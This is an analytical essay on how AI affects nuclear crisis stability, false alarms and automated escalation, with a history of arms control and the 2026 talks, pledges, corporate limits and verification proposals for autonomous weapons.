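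In a simple example, a country loses nothing if there is peace and 100 if it is struck first. If it strikes first, it loses somewhere between 10 and 60, with every value equally likely, and only its own leader knows the figure. A leader who thinks there is a 25% chance that the other side will strike expects to lose 25 by waiting. She strikes if her own figure is below 25, which is true of 30% of leaders.

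The other side can work this out, so it raises its estimate to 30%. At that estimate, 40% of leaders would strike. Once each side expects that, 60% would strike, and then all of them. The tipping point is 20%. If the estimate starts below that, at 15%, it falls to 10% and then to zero. Every leader in the example prefers peace to any war, including one she starts.

Technology can move the tipping point. If software that finds enemy missiles slightly reduces the losses from striking first (5 to 55 instead of 10 to 60), the tipping point drops to 10%, and half as much fear is enough to start the spiral.

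Real leaders don't reason this neatly, and most of them find it very hard to order a nuclear attack. The Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the lack of direct war to successful management rather than low risk. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, rushed work on Minuteman missiles in Montana left one crew physically able to launch without permission. Kempkey and colleagues doubt that methods that worked then, such as hotlines and hours of deliberation, will work as well when machines act faster.

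### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on enough weapons surviving a first strike for a state to retaliate. States protect them mainly by moving them, on trucks or in submarines. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could locate both the trucks and the submarines.

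A search for mobile launchers might combine radar satellites, which can see through cloud, with intercepted signals and records of where the launchers have been. Even a mediocre program could find most launchers if it searched often enough, as the earlier example of repeated searches showed.

But destroying most of the launchers is not enough for an attacker. The table gives the chance that no launcher survives, assuming that the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each one doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

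| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers is still more likely than not to suffer retaliation. A country with only ten launchers is in much more danger of losing them all. These figures would change if the failures were connected, since a single software flaw might spare many launchers at once, and a stolen communications code might expose them all.

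The launchers also keep moving after the software finds them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km. It could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads would narrow this down. If each warhead could destroy a launcher within 5 km, covering the whole area would take at least 16. The attacker therefore has to track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight, or attack from much closer.

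Submarines are harder to find. One that travels at 10 km/h for a day after its last detection could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of ocean. Software can pick out faint patterns in the noise from underwater microphones, and it could monitor thousands of them, while a navy has specialists for only a few. But it can't detect a sound that never reached a microphone, so the number and quality of the sensors may limit the search more than the analysis does.

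The defender can respond too. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. A missile force can use decoys, jam radar satellites and change its routes, and better software could help with all three. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might even make nuclear weapons easier to protect.

These points suggest that a first strike on a large arsenal is unlikely to succeed with expert-level analysis alone. But a state can't see how well its rival's search software works, so in a crisis it has to guess. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that a rival can find the weapons might undermine deterrence. A nervous government might then disperse its missiles, shorten its launch procedures or give local commanders more authority, and its rival might mistake any of these steps for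 preparations to attack.

### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket flames.

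Petrov may not have prevented a war, because he had no power to launch missiles and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. Accounts of his reasoning rely mostly on interviews he gave years later. Still, the warning system had raised a false alarm, and he had only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

A modern image recogniser trained on sunlit clouds would probably not have mistaken them for missiles, and no ceiling on AI capability would forbid such a system. Petrov also argued that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. The recogniser could not have made that inference, because it requires knowledge of war.

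False alarms can be frequent even if the sensor is almost perfect. A system that takes one reading a minute takes 525,600 a year. If each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false alarm, the system will produce one about every two years on average. The next table shows how often such an alarm gets past the person who reviews it.

| Share of false alarms the reviewer catches | Average time between missed alarms | Chance of at least one in 40 years |
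|---|---|---|
| 99% | 190 years | 19% |
| 90% | 19 years | 88% |
| 50% | 4 years | Almost 100% |

Automation bias could easily lower a reviewer's catch rate from 99% to 90%, and the drop would be hard to notice because the events in question happen only once every two years. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 90% would restore the rate to 99%, but only if the two make mistakes independently. If they both consult the same software, they may well make the same mistakes.

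American records suggest that Cold War procedures were better than this. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. None led to war. If every alarm had been equally dangerous, the procedures must have caught at least about 99.7% of them, since a lower rate would probably have let one through. But many of the alarms were presumably easy to dismiss, so the record is weaker evidence of how staff would have handled the worst ones. A false alarm that went uncaught also wouldn't necessarily have led to war, because leaders might have waited even if they believed it.

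A reviewer should also consider how likely a real attack is. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack is perhaps 1% a year, only about one in 54 alarms from the system in the example would be real, so it makes sense to doubt them. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance at 1% a day. If they were right, 87% of alarms from the same system would be real. If they had overestimated the risk, they would trust a false alarm during a crisis. Petrov's alarm came a few weeks after the airliner was shot down, when this mistake would have been easy to make.

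### Automated systems that provoke each other

Two automated systems might escalate by responding to each other, even if no sensor fails. People who worry about such a "flash war" usually compare it to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss in less than half an hour.

US regulators found that a large investor had used a program to sell futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This increased volume, so the first program sold faster. A five-second automatic pause in the futures market helped break the cycle. The selling program had worked as designed, but its designers had not foreseen how the other programs would respond to it.

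The same could happen with weapons. Suppose one country's defence system answers each attack with 90% of the force it received, and its rival's answers with 130%. Each round of responses makes the fighting 17% heavier, so after ten rounds it is nearly five times as heavy, even though the first country's system always used less force than it received. Leaders would have ten hours to stop the escalation if each round took an hour, but less than two minutes if each took ten seconds. Each country can test its own system, but it doesn't know the rule its rival's system follows.

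The comparison with markets has several weaknesses. Trading programs deal with each other every day, while the defence systems of two rivals rarely meet outside a crisis. They therefore have fewer chances to start a spiral, but engineers also have little experience to learn from. Weapons are also slower than trades. Drones and missiles have to fly to their targets, and launchers run out of ammunition, so a battlefield spiral might last long enough for someone to notice it. Cyberattacks have no such delay, and Scharre told Rodriguez he expects AI to spread fastest and most dangerously there.

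Exchanges, however, can cancel trades made at absurd prices, while nobody can undo a missile strike. Regulators can also order everyone in a market to pause, but Scharre notes that states have nobody above them to do this. They would have to agree on their own "circuit breakers", or build them into their own systems by requiring a person's approval after a certain number of shots. A country that did this alone would risk losing the first exchange of fire.

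No flash war has been documented, and the argument that one could happen rests mostly on an analogy with flash crashes in financial markets. But the argument assumes only simple programs connected to fast weapons, so if the danger is real, a limit on AI systems' intelligence would not remove it.

### Better warning and more time

Better AI could also make crises safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI advisers might be more reliable or rational than people, and Kempkey and colleagues think AI could improve early warning and crisis management.

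If a better recogniser made false alarms ten times rarer, in the example above there would be one every 19 years, and a reviewer who caught 90% of them would let one through every 190 years. This is the same rate as with the old sensor and a reviewer who caught 99%, so the better sensor would make up for quite a lot of automation bias. But if the reviewer came to trust the sensor so much that he caught only 10% of false alarms, he would let one through every 21 years.

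Good warning can also reduce the fear of surprise attack. In the earlier example, being struck first cost 100. If warning let a country protect some of its forces, cutting that cost to 80, the tipping point would rise from 20% to 33%. But software that recognises missile launchers can reduce this fear only for the side using it. It may also help that side plan a first strike, and the rival can't tell which use that side intends.

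Better analysis might also prevent wars that start because both sides expect to win. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each will settle for half the territory and they can avoid war. If each puts its chances at 65%, each wants at least 55, and no division satisfies both. Software that judged the balance of forces accurately could bring the two sides closer to agreement about who would win. Rendall and colleagues expect AI to make these estimates less accurate, because states can't count each other's AI systems by satellite as they can missiles. A ceiling with inspections might reduce this uncertainty a little, since each side would know how much computing power the other had.

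The strongest argument that AI could reduce accidental escalation is that it could give leaders more time. If software cut the checking of a missile warning from ten minutes to one, leaders would have nine more minutes to wait for radar, call the other side or do nothing. But they could also launch sooner, before the incoming missiles arrived. The same software would allow either choice, and an army that trains to launch quickly will probably find it hard to wait.

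## What arms control has achieved with partial limits and rules on use

In the spending models, a cap on one kind of military strength shifted spending to another kind only if the second could replace the first. Two of the best-known arms control treaties set partial limits, and they give some idea of how much competition moves to whatever is not limited.

### Battleships and cruisers

In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington. He proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, finished or on order, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 kept most of his plan. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of such ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could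 start building a new one for ten years.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many cruisers a navy could have. Many British cruisers of the First World War had displaced only about 4,000 tons, but navies now built up to the limit. By 1930, Britain and Australia had built or begun 15 of the new heavy cruisers and Japan 12, and the US Congress had authorised 23.

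A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped heavy cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Designers then turned to cruisers with smaller guns. Japan's Mogami class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the United States answered with the Brooklyn class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan had designed the Mogamis to take larger guns later, and it fitted them in 1939 and 1940, after the limits had lapsed.

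However, cruisers replaced only part of the battleship tonnage. The 45 heavy cruisers allowed in 1930 came to about 435,000 tons, less than a quarter of what Hughes had proposed to scrap. This comparison slightly overstates the treaty's effect, because navies would have retired some of the old battleships anyway. But neither the United States nor Japan laid down another battleship until 1937, which saved both a great deal of money.

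Some of the effort went into aircraft carriers, a more important weapon. The treaty let navies convert a few unfinished hulls into carriers, and two of the Japanese conversions, Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty also did little about the rivalry over China and the Pacific. When Japan decided it wanted more than its share, it gave two years' notice and left.

### Missiles and warheads

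The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped launchers on submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and engineers had just learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target.

By the later 1970s, the United States had 550 Minuteman missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads. It had also converted 31 submarines to carry 16 Poseidon missiles each, with about ten warheads per missile, or nearly 5,000 warheads. Together, these 1,046 launchers carried about 6,600 warheads. The Soviet Union put up to ten warheads on each of its 308 largest missiles. By the late 1980s, each country had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, although the number of launchers had changed much less.

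SALT I caused only some of this. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and would probably have continued without an agreement. But the freeze allowed these missiles and made them the obvious way to add strength.

The extra warheads also damaged crisis stability. Suppose an attacker uses two warheads on each enemy silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. Those two warheads destroy only one if the missile inside carries one, but ten if it carries ten. Missiles with many warheads therefore give each side more to gain from striking first and more to lose from waiting. Competition had moved to the number of warheads per missile, which made a crisis more dangerous than extra single-warhead missiles would have.

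SALT I let each side plan around a known number of enemy launchers, and both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites that counted them. A companion treaty limited missile defences to two sites in each country, later reduced to one, which removed one reason to build more warheads. In 1991, the START I treaty also limited warheads, to 6,000 on each side under its counting rules. New START, the last treaty in this line, expired in February 2026.

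Negotiators took eight years to limit the number of heavy cruisers and 19 to move from limiting launchers to limiting warheads. Ships and missiles take years to build, so these delays were harmful but tolerable. Ukrainian and Russian engineers, by contrast, change their drones within weeks. If a capability ceiling moved military competition toward more copies, faster responses and closer links between software and weapons, negotiators who followed the old timetable would reach agreement very late.

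### When armed forces have kept rules on use

A rule on use limits what armed forces may do with a weapon they are allowed to have. In the 1930s, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. A submarine that surfaced to help a crew could be attacked, so following the rule took away most of the submarine's military value. The rule did not hold in the Second World War. A German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia on the first day of Britain's war with Germany, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

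The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, did better. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union held large stocks during the Second World War but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. Each expected retaliation, and gas was of limited use against soldiers with masks. Italy did use gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could do little in return.

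In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on rules for naval encounters, such as keeping clear of each other's formations and not aiming guns at passing ships. Officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement worked fairly well because the other ship's crew saw any violation and neither navy gave up much by following the rules.

Autonomous weapons have more in common with submarines than with gas. Terminal guidance may raise a drone's hit rate several times over under jamming, so requiring a human to make the final decision could make an army much less effective. The enemy usually can't see whether a human made that decision.

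### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is usually cited as a case where states banned a weapon before anyone used it.

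The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. In 2023, they asked a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the convention's politics were so difficult that its 2025 annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting a week later, delegates congratulated each other but disagreed about what they had achieved, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the elements a "monumental result". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes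 and the deletion of important paragraphs.

The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and timing. Both points come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. Under the elements, states should keep such weapons under responsible human command and limit their types of target and their area and time of operation. States should also make it possible to stop the weapons where feasible, and guard against automation bias. The elements also say that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

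This description probably leaves out drones that attack a target their pilot has marked, but it covers the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia if that drone chose its own target. Lavender and Maven are not weapons under it, since people order the attacks. A treaty built on these elements could cover the weapons that a ceiling does not restrict, but it would do very little about automated command through decision-support software.

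### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. 日本時事新聞 compares the several proposals before them with the outcome.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
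| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| *Adopted* | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The experts now have two years to write the instrument by consensus and to recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that states at least had a mandate to "elaborate within two years" and that a binding agreement was still possible (A News). The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so any opponent of a binding protocol can block a recommendation to adopt one.

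The United States prefers a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It argues that well-used autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia's delegate similarly told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war, already fully applies. He supported human control but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. A state could then count an officer's order to launch a thousand drones as human control of everything they attack.

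China's position is less clear. Its delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the ambiguity calculated, since China supports a binding instrument, but only once conditions have "matured". This lets China appear more open than the United States without accepting any limit soon.

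The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict the rest. Both bans depend on how a weapon is built and used, so they would apply even to weapons with simple software. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had asked for a protocol within a year. The three groups accused some states of exploiting the consensus rule to block progress.

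### Majorities without the main producers

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the committee's 2023 vote, and the UN lists the Assembly's 2024 vote.

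| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2026, committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support has hardly changed in three years, but the United States has joined the opponents. This may be partly because the resolutions now ask for more. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report on states' views. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, asked states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 text called for the negotiations themselves. China abstained in both 2023 and 2026.

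Voting for a resolution is also easier for a state than joining a treaty. A News reports that Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states speaking in favour of a treaty at the conference, well short of 163.

Supporters could go around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out that under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members, at least 65, can have the UN call a conference to negotiate a protocol. Panama suggested exploring this in September. The General Assembly could also start its own talks. Campaigners took a similar route outside the convention with anti-personnel mines, and states signed a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several European states bordering Russia or its allies have recently left.

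Japan, India and South Korea argue that the talks must include the major military powers. This argument is stronger for slowing an arms race than for protecting civilians from the weapons of smaller armies. A treaty without the United States, Russia, Israel and China would leave out most of the leading developers, but many states with smaller armies might still sign it. Austria replies that more discussion without a clear aim won't settle the questions left open after a decade of talks. Both sides may be right, in which case states have to choose between a weak text with the major powers and a stronger one without them.

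### Promises about nuclear weapons

The four nuclear-armed states that have publicly promised human control did so in different words.

| State | Promise |
|---|---|
| United States (2022) | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Britain (2022) | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France (2022, in a statement with the United States and Britain) | "Human control and involvement" in the same critical actions |
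| China (2024, with the United States) | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The American and French promises cover the information leaders receive as well as the launch order. An early-warning program that reported an attack directly to a president, with no officer like Petrov to question it, would break both promises. It would not clearly break the promise China made with the United States, because the president would still decide. None of the four promises sets a minimum time for that decision or requires a source of information independent of the software.

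In 2025, the General Assembly went further and demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command systems that use AI. Mexico proposed the resolution (Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The UN records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did the United States, Britain and France. Those last three had already promised roughly what the resolution demanded, so their votes are poor evidence that they want to automate a launch. They presumably objected to other parts of the text or to being bound by it.

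None of the promises comes with inspections. An inspector would need to see how warnings reach the leader and how orders reach the missiles, which are among a state's best-kept secrets. That secrecy also makes it hard for a government that keeps its promise to reassure a rival. The promises may still help inside each country, because an officer or engineer asked to automate a step can cite them as a reason not to.

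### The Pentagon's own rule

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people think it does. A commander who chooses where and when to release an autonomous weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves each target.

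Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, whether realistic tests show that it works as intended and whether operators can understand it. Weapons that defend ships and bases under an operator's supervision, such as the Phalanx, are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

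The directive binds the armed forces more tightly than any UN document, because officials who ignore it can lose their jobs. But the Pentagon wrote it and can rewrite it, although Congress has required notice of changes. The board set up under the January 2026 AI strategy might be able to waive parts of it. The directive applies only to weapons, so it does not cover target lists and other decision support.

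### A company's two limits

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had accepted most military uses but refused two: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

In his statement, Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said fully autonomous ones might prove necessary for defence, but he considered today's frontier models too unreliable to run them. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that the law had not kept up with AI's ability to combine personal data, which the government can buy without a warrant.

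Pentagon officials replied that they didn't intend to do either thing, and that surveillance of this kind was already illegal. Their main objection was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations soldiers may carry out. This is a serious objection, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters, and a commander can't stop during an attack to ask what a contract means. But if the Pentagon didn't want to do either thing, the limits would have restricted it little. Its position makes most sense if it wanted to avoid setting a precedent or to keep its options open.

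When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy could use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington left in place a designation made under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were provisional, and neither decided whether a supplier may keep such limits in a military contract.

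OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and accepted all lawful uses. The published terms bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and an amendment a few days later barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes would not loosen them. The weapons clause still adds little to the Pentagon's existing directive, which does not require a person to approve every target.

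OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep its own safety filters and have security-cleared staff involved. The cloud condition may matter more than the wording on weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre, and OpenAI can tell whether it has handed over a copy of the model.

A company's limit applies only to that company's models. The Pentagon already used Grok in Maven, and armies can download other models without a contract. Most attack drones run small recognition models from other developers. Anthropic's refusal therefore had little direct effect on the autonomous weapons now in use. It could matter more for general-purpose models that plan and direct operations, since few companies make the best ones.

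### Why use is hard to inspect

Inspectors can look for signs of a large training run, which needs a building full of chips, draws megawatts of power and lasts for days or weeks. But they might have to know which menu option a soldier selected to tell whether a weapon is autonomous. A Patriot battery, for example, looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode.

An inspection also goes out of date much faster. Refitting the Mogami cruisers took months in a dockyard, where other navies had some chance of noticing. An army could show inspectors 10,000 drones that need a person's approval to attack, then remove that requirement with a software update on the first night of a war. It would also hesitate to show anyone the code, because an enemy who understood how the drones recognise targets could learn to fool them.

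In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records after the event. It would work roughly like this:

1. The weapon system records what the operator saw and did before each attack.
2. A computer calculates a short code from the record, and the army gives the code to an international body. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but any change to the record would produce a different one.
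3. If the body later has doubts about an attack, it asks for the full record and checks that it matches the code.

Random checks of attack records could be quite effective at detecting unapproved attacks. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks a month, 1% of them without anyone's approval. Inspectors who examined 200 records chosen at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>). The army could leave those attacks out of the records, so inspectors would also have to compare the records with wreckage and damage on the ground. They could do this only where they were allowed in.

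Rules about hardware would be easier to check. Investigators could tell from the wreckage that the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no radio. A treaty could require any drone able to recognise people or vehicles to have a working link to its operator. Jamming would make this requirement harder to meet, although fibre-optic drones already have a link that jammers can't cut. Investigators who found no link would know that nobody could have called off the attack, but they couldn't tell from a link alone whether anyone had used it.

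The missile treaties suggest a blunter rule. Satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, so under SALT II, signed in 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union counted every missile of a type tested with several warheads as if it carried several. States could likewise treat every drone of a type that had ever selected its own targets as autonomous, whatever its current setting. This would remove most of the advantage of hiding a setting, but drone tests would be harder to detect than long-range missile tests, which are visible to radar and satellites, because a company can test a drone in a field. The rule might also cover so many drones that no army at war would accept it.

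States could also regulate behaviour that the other side can see. Horowitz and Scharre suggest an agreement on autonomous vehicles, modelled on the naval rules of 1972. It might require uncrewed boats and aircraft to stay a set distance from a rival's ships, and sailors could see whether they did. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. That would help honest governments copy good practice, but it would not detect false reports.

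For decision-support software, each country would have to do most of the checking itself. Maven and similar programs could record what each reviewer saw, how long the review lasted and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee with clearance could then find out whether people had approved names in 20 seconds, without showing the targets to a foreign state. Staff could leave a page open without reading it, so inspectors would also want to test reviewers with planted errors.
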